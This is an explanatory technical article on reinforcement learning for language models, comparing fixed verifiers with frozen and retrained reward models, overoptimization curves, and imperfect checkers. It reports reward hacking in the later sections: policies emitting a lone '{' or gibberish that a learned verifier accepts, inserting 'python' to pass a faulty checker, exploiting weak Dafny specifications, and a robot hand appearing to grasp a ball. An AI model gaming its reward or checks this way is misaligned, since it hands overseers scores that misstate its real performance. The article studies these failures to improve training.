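# Fixed verifiers and periodically retrained reward models in reinforcement learning recipes for language models

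## The training loop, verifiers, reward models and recipes

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions and adjusting the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. For a language model, the action is a response to a prompt, written one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the score is called the reward. Developers use reinforcement learning after a model has learned to predict text from large collections of documents, and they rely on it for mathematics, programming and conversation.

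The reward can come from a verifier, a program or model that checks a response against a stated criterion, such as a reference answer or a set of unit tests. A verifier usually stays the same throughout training. When no program can check the relevant quality, such as whether a summary is good, developers train a reward model, a separate network that learns from human comparisons to score responses. They may train it once and keep it fixed, or retrain it as the language model changes. Much of the recent advice on running reinforcement learning comes from experiments with fixed verifiers.

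### One update

The language model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. In each update, the training program draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes responses to them. A verifier or reward model scores each response. The program then subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the policy's usual score on that prompt, to get the response's advantage. It adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual form of this adjustment, which multiplies the gradient of each action's log probability by the action's advantage, averages the results over the batch, and moves the weights in the direction of that average.

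In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reasoning puzzles together with programs that check the answers. One puzzle shows a grid of numbers and asks for the path with the smallest sum from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. For the grid with rows 2 7 3 1, 5 1 8 4, 3 6 2 9 and 1 4 7 2, the smallest sum is 24, while a solver that always steps to the smaller neighbour gets 25. Suppose the policy writes four responses, one ending in 24 and three in 25. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and subtracting their mean of 0.25 gives an advantage of 0.75 for the correct response and −0.25 for each of the others. The update favours the whole text of the correct response, including the reasoning. If all four responses had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt.

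### How a verifier and a reward model produce the score

The checker for the grid puzzle is a few lines of code. It extracts the number between the answer tags, computes the lowest cost, and returns 1 if they match. Checkers for ordinary maths problems are even simpler. In *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open family of language models, the checker for GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, compares the final number in the response with the reference answer. A correct response earns a reward of 10 and any other earns 0.

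A reward model takes more work. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI system described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers saw between four and nine responses to a prompt and ranked them, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The developers took a language model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, removed its final layer, and trained it to output a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and a response. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores determines how likely a labeller is to prefer one response to the other:

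P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With y₁ as the response the labeller preferred, the loss to minimise is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

averaged over all comparisons. Equal scores imply a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69; a lead of 2 for the preferred response implies a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13.

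Unlike the grid checker's output, this score depends on noisy labels and has no natural zero. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The loss constrains only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. Developers therefore set the zero themselves. InstructGPT's developers shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged 0. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set both the zero and the scale by normalizing scores for the original model's outputs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

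### Two baselines

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm of Schulman and colleagues, learns its baseline. It trains a value function alongside the policy, a network that predicts the reward to come from the prompt and the response so far. A response that scores above the prediction has a positive advantage. Because the policy keeps improving, the value function has to train throughout the run on the rewards that responses receive. InstructGPT's developers initialized the value function from a copy of the reward model. *Tulu 3* reports doing the same even in runs scored by a verifier, after this gave better GSM8K test results than initializing from the language model.

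Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use the extra network. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and their mean score is the baseline, as in the grid example. The standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which turns the advantages 0.75 and −0.25 into 1.73 and −0.58. Wolfe notes in the explanatory essay *GRPO++* that GRPO saves the memory and computation of a second network but needs many responses per prompt for a steady estimate. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used 16 responses to each of 48 prompts. They compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all, and found that the three performed about equally well.

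A value function is trained on rewards from earlier updates, so those rewards still affect the baseline it provides in later ones, whereas GRPO computes a new baseline from the scores of each group of responses.

### The importance ratio and the KL penalty

Writing responses is slow, so training programs often make several updates from one batch, or let some machines go on writing while others train. Either way the policy may learn from a response that an earlier version of itself wrote. The importance ratio corrects for the mismatch:

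ρ = π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

The ratio divides the response's probability under the current policy π by its probability under the policy that generated it. Most programs compute this ratio separately for each token. If a token had probability 0.20 under the earlier policy and has 0.25 now, its ratio is 1.25, and the update weights the token's advantage by that ratio.

Large ratios can cause large policy updates, which PPO limits by clipping. With a clip range of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage adds nothing more to the objective once its ratio rises above 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage adds nothing more once its ratio falls below 0.8. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot-control tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other limit on updates, the average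 was −0.39, worse than random, mostly because of a very low score on one task. Because the ratio is calculated only from probabilities, it corrects for changes in the policy between generating text and training on it, but not for a score that is no longer valid.

The KL penalty compares the policy with a different model and for a different reason. The comparison is with the reference model, usually the model from which reinforcement learning began, and the aim is to stop the policy from drifting too far from it. With the penalty included, training seeks to maximise

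E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward. The KL divergence in the second is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours responses that are improbable under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how strongly the divergence is penalised. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss.

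Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep the policy's outputs within the range of texts on which the reward model is valid. InstructGPT's developers used it for a similar reason, to limit overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

The effect of β is easiest to see in the policy that exactly maximises the objective. Lambert derives this policy in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training. It multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy favours the better one by about 7 to 1 when β is 0.5 and by about 22,000 to 1 when β is 0.1. Because this policy depends on reward and β only through the ratio r/β, doubling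 every reward has the same effect on it as halving β. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

*Tulu 3* keeps this objective for its verifier runs but replaces the reward model with the verifier. Khatri and colleagues drop the KL term, as many recent recipes for reasoning models do. Lambert links dropping the term to verifiable rewards being much less prone to overoptimization.

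### Recipes and ablations

A recipe is the full list of choices that define a training run: the loss, the baseline, the clip range, β, the batch size, how old a sample may be, and how long to train. An ablation tests one of these choices by changing it while keeping the others fixed.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing reinforcement learning recipes, mostly on maths problems with a verifier. They assembled a recipe called ScaleRL and then ran leave-one-out ablations. Each ablation returned one choice to its earlier setting and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most variants approached a similar final pass rate and differed mainly in how much computation they needed to do so.

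One of their results shows that the effect of a design choice can depend on the rest of the recipe. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision raised the estimated ceiling on the pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61 when they added it to an earlier version of the recipe. Removing it from the finished recipe made little difference for a model of the same size. Ablation results may also depend on the verifier, which never varied in these maths experiments.

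*Tulu 3* offers weak evidence that the source of reward affects the choice of training settings. Its 8-billion-parameter PPO runs used the same learning rate, batch size and clip range with a reward model as with a verifier. But the reward-model runs made one pass over each batch and lasted 300,000 episodes (an episode is one prompt and one response), while the verifier runs made four passes and lasted 100,000. The team also tried stronger KL penalties with the verifier, with β up to 0.15, compared with at most 0.05 for the reward model. No experiment isolates the reason for these differences, so they don't establish that the two kinds of reward require different settings.

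### Samples, labels and the reward model

During training, developers can renew the samples (the responses the policy learns from), the labels (judgements, usually human, about which responses are better) or the reward model (the network fitted to those labels). Retraining the reward model to keep up with the policy generally requires new labels on recent samples, but developers can generate new samples without collecting new labels or retraining the reward model.

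| Kind of run | Samples | Preference labels | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed verifier | New throughout | None needed | One checker throughout |
| Frozen reward model | New throughout | Collected before the run | One reward model throughout |
| Refreshed reward model | New throughout | Collected again during the project | A succession of reward models |

Ziegler and colleagues used both fixed and periodically retrained reward models. In their summarization runs, PPO trained the policy on 2 million episodes in batches of 512, or about 3,900 batches. The policy generated these samples as it trained, so they were equally fresh with either kind of reward model. In what the team calls the offline case, a single reward model scored every batch. In the online case, labellers kept judging new outputs, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times after its first training, so each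 version scored about 195 batches on average.

Other writers use "online" differently. In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024), it means that every iteration uses new samples, new labels and a newly fitted reward model, which is close to Ziegler and colleagues' usage. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) defines it by the algorithm's ability to request new preference labels during training. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) calls a method online when the current policy writes the responses and a given reward model scores them immediately, even if the reward model never changes. A survey, *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition. It notes that some researchers classify training against a fixed reward model as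 offline because a static model cannot substitute for the real environment, but the survey itself counts such training as online. A claim that online training works better may therefore concern fresh samples, fresh labels or a fresh reward model, whereas the terms "frozen" and "refreshed" specify whether the reward changes.

Descriptions of the training loop often assume a frozen reward model. Wolfe, for example, contrasts the value function, which trains alongside the policy, with reward models, which are fixed when reinforcement learning begins. But *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* already notes that developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons on the current best policy, then training a new reward model and a new policy. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons still came from its supervised models. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits repeated collection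 with significant gains in Anthropic's Claude project and Meta's Llama 2. In each cycle, developers must decide what to do with the old samples and their scores, whether to keep the value function, which reference model to use, how large β should be and how long to train before the next replacement. Some settings they tuned under a fixed reward may no longer be right once the reward changes.

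## Why a frozen reward model loses accuracy as the policy changes

A frozen reward model gives a particular response the same score throughout a run. Its accuracy can still fall, because accuracy is an average over the responses the policy currently writes, and training changes those responses. Reward lag is the distance the policy has moved since developers collected the reward model's training data.

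### The best fit changes with the policy

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats the loss of accuracy as a distribution shift from the labelled responses, written by a policy π₁, to the responses of a later version of that policy, πₜ.

1. Developers fit the reward model to comparisons between responses from π₁. As the number of comparisons grows without limit, the fit approaches r₁, which has the lowest average loss on such pairs among all the functions the network can represent.
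2. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable, so the responses that need scores now come from πₜ.
3. Some function rₜ has the lowest average loss on pairs from πₜ. On those pairs r₁ can at best equal rₜ, and it generally does worse.
4. The updates go on using r₁ to calculate advantages. They push the policy towards responses that r₁ scores highly, even where rₜ would give them low scores.

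The third step assumes that the network cannot represent the true preference exactly. Its best fit is then a compromise that is most accurate on the responses π₁ produces often, and more comparisons from π₁ only bring the fitted network closer to r₁. Statisticians call this covariate shift under misspecification. The inputs change while the rule that links them to labels stays the same, and the model family does not contain that rule.

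In an invented example, a reward model that fits the first policy's responses exactly ranks a later policy's responses in the wrong order. Suppose the quality of a response depends only on its length L, in hundreds of words, and the true reward is 4L − L², which peaks at 200 words. The reward model's score is wL, where w is a constant. The first policy writes responses of 50 or 150 words, with true rewards of 1.75 and 3.75. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers prefer the longer response 88% of the time, which w = 2 predicts exactly. Training against this score makes responses longer. Once the policy writes responses of 250 or 350 words, the true rewards are 3.75 and 1.75, so labellers would prefer the shorter response 88% of the time and the best w is −2. The frozen reward model still predicts an 88% preference for the longer one. Its loss on the new pairs is 1.89, compared with 0.37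 for the best fit and 0.69 for a model that scores every response equally. Collecting more comparisons from the first policy would not correct the error, because w = 2 would still fit them best.

Ackermann and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the extra loss of an ordinary reward model, and the bound does not shrink to zero as data accumulate. The bound therefore does not rule out a lasting error, but showing that such errors occur requires an example like the one above. In their toy task, the reward model's accuracy fell as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then declined.

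### When the reward model can represent the true preference

Suppose the reward model in the example has coefficients for both L and L², so that it can represent the true function. Comparisons between 50-word and 150-word responses still cannot identify that function, because the straight line with w = 2 fits them equally well. But if the first policy occasionally writes 250 words, labellers will split evenly between 150 and 250 words, and only the true function will fit both sets of comparisons. Given enough of these comparisons, the reward model will also score 350-word responses correctly, even though no labeller has seen one.

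If the family contains the true reward function, r₁ and rₜ can be the same function, and unlimited old data removes the error. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) states this result for a finite set of responses and a fixed distribution of comparisons, where the fitted scores converge to the true rewards as the sample grows. The comparisons must link every response to the others. Language models meet that condition in principle because they give every possible response some probability, but for some responses the probability may be so small that no dataset of realistic size contains them.

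### Errors on rarely sampled responses

Zhu and colleagues show how a reward model can fail on a finite dataset, using three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first response with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. Over 1,000 comparisons, the observed frequencies settle near the true ones. In the single comparison with the third response, the worse response wins with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. When it does, the loss keeps falling as the fitted gap widens, so the best fit puts the third response infinitely far above the first. A policy that maximises the fitted reward then always chooses the third response over the first, even though its true reward is lower.

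Real reward models do not reach infinite scores, because developers stop training early and the network shares what it learns between similar responses. The more general problem is that a policy trained to maximise the score will find a poor response that won its comparison by chance. If ten poor responses had each been compared with the good one once, the chance that at least one of them won would be 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or about 96%. Zhu and colleagues also prove that a larger dataset does not prevent such errors if the rare cases become rarer as the dataset grows. For any sample size, they can construct a three-response problem in which the score-maximising policy picks a wrong response with probability at least 0.09.

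Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, separate the two ways in which reward errors harm the policy. Let r* be the true reward, r̂ the learned one, π̂ the policy that exactly maximises r̂ minus the KL penalty, and π any policy to compare it with. On the true reward minus the same penalty, π̂ falls short of π by

E_π[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*] − β · KL(π ‖ π̂)

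The first term measures how much the reward model r̂ underrates responses from π, and the second measures how much it overrates responses from the trained policy π̂. The second is harder to control because π̂ was trained on r̂'s scores and so disproportionately produces responses that r̂ overrates.

Their theory assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The reward model can therefore represent the true reward exactly, and all its errors come from missing data. Uncertainty about a feature's weight shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons in which the two responses differ on that feature. If the features vary independently, the uncertainty is about 0.01 for a feature that differs by one unit in each of 10,000 comparisons, and about 0.5 for a feature that differs by one unit in only four. The remedies they analyse are subtracting the uncertainty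 from the score, which they call pessimism, and collecting new labels where the uncertainty is large.

Training magnifies these errors. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the optimal policy weights responses by exp(r̂/β), so reward errors are weighted exponentially. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one such case, in which the reward model had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies, the policy produced more and more of them, and training collapsed.

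### Gao and colleagues' curves

The best-known measurements of overoptimization come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels at every stage of many runs would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked their scores from the gold model.

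They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights alone, and its divergence from the initial policy has a formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. With a and b for the fitted constants, the gold score followed

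best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Setting the derivative of each gold-score formula to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, a − 2bd = 0, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) with a height of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, a − b·log d − b = 0, so it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) with a height of b·exp(a/b − 1).

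With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the true reward in a reinforcement learning run peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20. If training continues to twice that distance, the true reward drops to 1.10, and at d = 12.2 it returns to its starting value of zero. For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, equivalent to choosing the best of about 147 responses.

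The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they checked them up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so the team does not expect it to hold for very small distances. KL divergence is not a common scale for the two methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence to reach the same scores.

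Gao and colleagues connect the constants a and b to different kinds of error. If the learned score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for the score partly selects for noise. When the noise and the true reward have equal variance, half of each gain in the score is a gain in true reward. This noise lowers the slope, which a captures, but never makes the true reward fall. They attribute the fall, and most of b, to responses outside the reward model's training distribution, such as very long answers when length had been a good sign of quality among the labelled ones. In their reinforcement learning runs, a barely depended on the size of the reward model, while b decreased smoothly as the model grew. The link between b and distribution shift is an interpretation, because the experiments did not vary the shift separately.

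### What later work confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, the reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about as well. The data therefore support the rise and fall more firmly than the formula's logarithmic term.

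The 2022 experiments left the role of dataset size unclear: more comparisons helped, but a and b followed no tidy rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence the policy may spend, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}

Both the policy's divergence from the reference model and the number of comparisons limit the gain in true reward. A policy within divergence K of the reference model can gain at most σ√(2K), where σ is the spread of true rewards among responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies only about σ√(2·log N) above the mean. Once K exceeds log M, the comparisons provide no further information to guide the policy. Doubling the useful divergence therefore requires squaring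 the number of comparisons, say from 1,000 to a million, and raises the attainable gain by about 41%. In tests with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The tests used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the reference model's responses, so they do not show how closely a PPO or GRPO run would follow the formula.

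A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how accurate it will stay as the policy changes. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories. The current policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a frozen language model judged which was better, and the update favoured the winner. On a fixed set of human-written stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold evaluator, a model trained on Reddit votes, more often than judges that answered at once. But the judges that answered at once produced policies with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. With one reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the policy's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of the same judge was at 542. The reasoning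 judges and those that answered at once were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not have caused the lower peaks. The gold evaluator may have lost accuracy on the later stories too.

A frozen reward model does not always fail when the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge on answers from four language models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth. It then checked the judge's probabilities against an answer key on all 25,600 samples in each run. The stated probability of correctness differed from the observed frequency by 0.074 on average, about half the gap for a comparison judge. The judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports results for a 1.4-billion-parameter summarization policy that had already been trained directly on a set of comparisons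 and won 49.7% of its matches against human-written summaries. Further training against a reward model fitted to those same comparisons raised the win rate to 59.3%, while a second pass of direct training raised it only to 52.2%. A change in the policy makes reward model errors possible, and their size depends on how far the policy moves and how well the reward model generalises.

### Why a correct checker does not have this problem

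The smallest sum in the grid puzzle is 24, so an answer of 24 is correct whichever policy wrote it. The puzzle's checker was not fitted to a sample of responses, so it has no fit that could become outdated as the policy changes, and it makes no errors on any policy's outputs.

This immunity comes from being correct on every possible response, and a learned reward model with that property would share it. A fixed checker with a loophole is not immune, because a policy can move towards the loophole just as it moves towards a reward model's errors. "Correct" also refers only to the stated criterion. The grid checker verifies the final number, not the reasoning before it.

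### Which errors retraining can correct

Retraining on labelled outputs of the current policy replaces r₁ with an estimate of rₜ and adds comparisons of responses that the old data barely covered. In the length example, new labels on the 250-word and 350-word responses would change w from 2 to −2, and training would shorten the responses again. Near 200 words the best w is zero, so the reward no longer favours longer or shorter responses. The correction holds only near the new data. A straight line fitted near 200 words still gives the wrong reward to 50-word responses, and the new reward model begins to accumulate reward lag as soon as training resumes.

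Developers can also refit the reward model without new labels, as Ackermann and colleagues do, by giving more weight to old comparisons of responses that the current policy is likely to produce. This addresses the misspecified fit but adds no information about responses that nobody compared.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of repeated retraining from their formula. They assume that a and b stay the same for every reward model and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. If k rounds cover a total distance d in equal parts, the final true reward is

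R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

In the earlier example, with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the policy reached a true reward of 1.10 at d = 9.0 with a single reward model. Replacing the reward model halfway would give 3.58, twice the single model's peak of 1.79. These figures follow from assumptions that the team did not test, and the formula must fail at some point because it implies unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds. Of the two coefficients, only b appears in the extra term, so retraining in this model offsets the part of the error that grows with distance. It does not remove the part captured by a, such as the share of each gain that goes to noise.

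Retraining cannot correct biased labels, because new labels from the same people will have the same bias. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what people actually want, and they give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. Suppose the labellers in the length example favour long responses and add 2 undeserved points for each hundred words. Their choices then follow 6L − L², which peaks at 300 words instead of 200. Each retrained reward model will fit those choices well, and the policy will settle near 300 words, where the true reward is 3 instead of the maximum of 4.

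## Verifiers that err, are repaired or are trained

A fixed verifier avoids reward lag only if it judges every possible response correctly. Most verifiers in use reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. Developers repair them, and some are networks that keep training while the policy learns.

### How random errors change the update

Let ρ⁻ be the share of correct responses that a verifier rejects and ρ⁺ the share of wrong responses that it accepts. If the errors are random, correct responses earn 1 − ρ⁻ on average and wrong ones earn ρ⁺, so the gap between them is

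J = 1 − ρ⁻ − ρ⁺

The gap J between the rates at which a verifier accepts correct and wrong answers is 1 if the verifier makes no errors. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain that after the group's mean score is subtracted, the average advantage is J times what it would be with an error-free verifier. A verifier that rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones has J = 0.7, so an update carries 70% of the usual signal on average. At J = 0 the scores contain no information about correctness, and below zero they favour wrong answers.

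According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), errors that leave J positive mostly slow training, while more computation cannot fix a run with J at or below zero. For a given J, wrong acceptances often do more damage than wrong rejections. Gupta and Joshi cite a code-writing experiment in which the final score was 20.8 with no errors. At J = 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances.

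These results depend on the errors being random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Gupta and Joshi flipped unit-test results at random and drew new flips each time a prompt came up again. They report that flipping up to 15% of the results for whole groups of responses lowered validation reward by less than 2 points. But they note that such noise does not model errors a verifier makes consistently. A checker that rejects decimals rejects them every time, and the policy can learn from that.

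### Wrong rejections

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based maths checkers on a strong reasoning model's answers to problems from four training datasets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average. Such rules can fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or "3 hours" with "180 minutes". GPT-4o labelled the test answers, and human annotators who checked 1,000 examples agreed with it closely.

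The share of correct answers a checker accepts depends heavily on how developers configure it. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. *TinyV* (2025) traces most wrong rejections to ordinary words in the response or the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected responses in that project's audit were correct. This is a share of the rejections, so it is not comparable with the 14% above, which is a share of the correct answers.

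A verifier that wrongly rejects a good response withholds its reward, and longer training does not necessarily make up for this. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a rule-based checker and reached an average of 55.0 on six maths benchmarks. When they added a small language model to recheck every rejected answer, the average rose to 57.3, and more computation did not close the gap. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise finds that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check with rules.

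Policies also adapt to wrong rejections. Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that began answering in Chinese because its fixed checker wrongly rejected answers in English.

### Wrong acceptances and learned exploitation

Language models used as judges tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares two verifiers on answers to 500 maths problems. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the language model judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. Since at least 81 of the 500 answers were correct, at most 419 were wrong, and the judge accepted at least 40% of the wrong ones.

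A small set of unit tests can also pass wrong programs, because it covers only a few inputs. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured what this does to training. Two sets of runs used the same 250 programming tasks, 1.5-billion-parameter model and five random seeds, for 400 steps each. One set used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a replacement suite of about 105 per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on held-out tasks the models trained on the larger suite scored only 0.20 points higher, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75.

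Zhang also inspected the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger suite and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, and training did not increase their share even though it rewarded them. This result covers small models and short runs.

A policy begins to exploit a verifier's errors when it can produce wrongly accepted answers often enough for training to reinforce them. In an arithmetic experiment by Gupta and Joshi, the checker also accepted wrong answers when the response contained the word "python". The final pass rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a loophole worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

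The initial error rate is a poor guide to this outcome. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compared two verifiers on another arithmetic task. One accepted wrong answers within a range on both sides of the true answer, and the other accepted only the half of that range on one side. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training ended worse because the reward consistently pushed the policy to that side. With both verifiers, the share of wrong answers accepted rose close to 1 during training. Each verifier stayed fixed, but its error rate changed with the policy's outputs, as a frozen reward model's does.

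Huang and colleagues saw the same thing happen with a learned verifier. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to judge maths answers, which raised its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 on answers that the rules had rejected. When they used it in reinforcement learning, the reward surged after about 450 iterations while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single symbol such as "{", or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct. A different verifier, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. The original version of the exploited verifier had been less accurate on the test data but was not visibly exploited, so accuracy on a fixed set of answers could not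 have predicted which verifier would fail.

Models can exploit a reward even when it comes from a formal proof checker. Dafny is a programming language whose tools prove that a program satisfies a written specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis, Tan (2026) trained models on Dafny tasks and raised the verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%. Part of the gain came from models exploiting weak specifications, which allowed valid proofs for programs that did not solve the intended problem.

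### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

Two OpenAI audits of coding benchmarks show how hard it is to write tests that accept all correct solutions and only those. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Three software engineers reviewed each problem when OpenAI built the set.

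OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of those problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need, such as a function name that appears nowhere in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems had no faults, the overall rate would be about 16%.

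OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter marked 286 tasks as suspect. Software agents and a researcher confirmed 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Most of the faults were overly strict tests or unclear prompts. But the engineers named low test coverage, which lets incomplete solutions pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

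Both benchmarks are evaluation sets, so neither audit measures errors in a training reward. But developers also build training environments from project histories and the tests that came with them. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of one such environment, R2E-Gym, which found that a wrong solution could pass the tests in at least 25% of the sampled tasks. The auditors deliberately searched for those solutions, and a policy might not come across them.

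### Repairing the checker and changing the prompts

Repairing a checker during a run changes the reward. Suppose the reference answer to a maths problem is 448/15625 and the checker rejects the equal decimal 0.028672. The policy writes four responses, one with the fraction, one with the decimal and two with wrong answers. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the decimal response has an advantage of −0.25. After the repair the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the same response has an advantage of 0.5, so training now makes it more likely instead of less. Scores stored before the repair are out of date, as they would be if developers had replaced a reward model, and a value function trained on them will predict too little reward.

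A change in the mix of prompts can shift the average reward just as a change in the checker can. Suppose the policy solves 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones. If three quarters of the prompts are easy, the average reward is 0.65. If developers reverse the proportions, it drops to 0.35, although neither the policy nor the checker has changed. Each response keeps its score, and GRPO's baseline for each prompt is unaffected because it comes only from responses to that prompt. Developers can tell the two cases apart by rescoring a saved set of responses, since the scores will differ only if the checker has changed.

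Some repairs remove tasks without changing the reward on those that remain. Tan removed tasks with weak specifications, and training on the rest, with several attempts per problem, raised the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. Adding unit tests to a task, by contrast, changes the score of every program that passed the old tests but fails the new ones.

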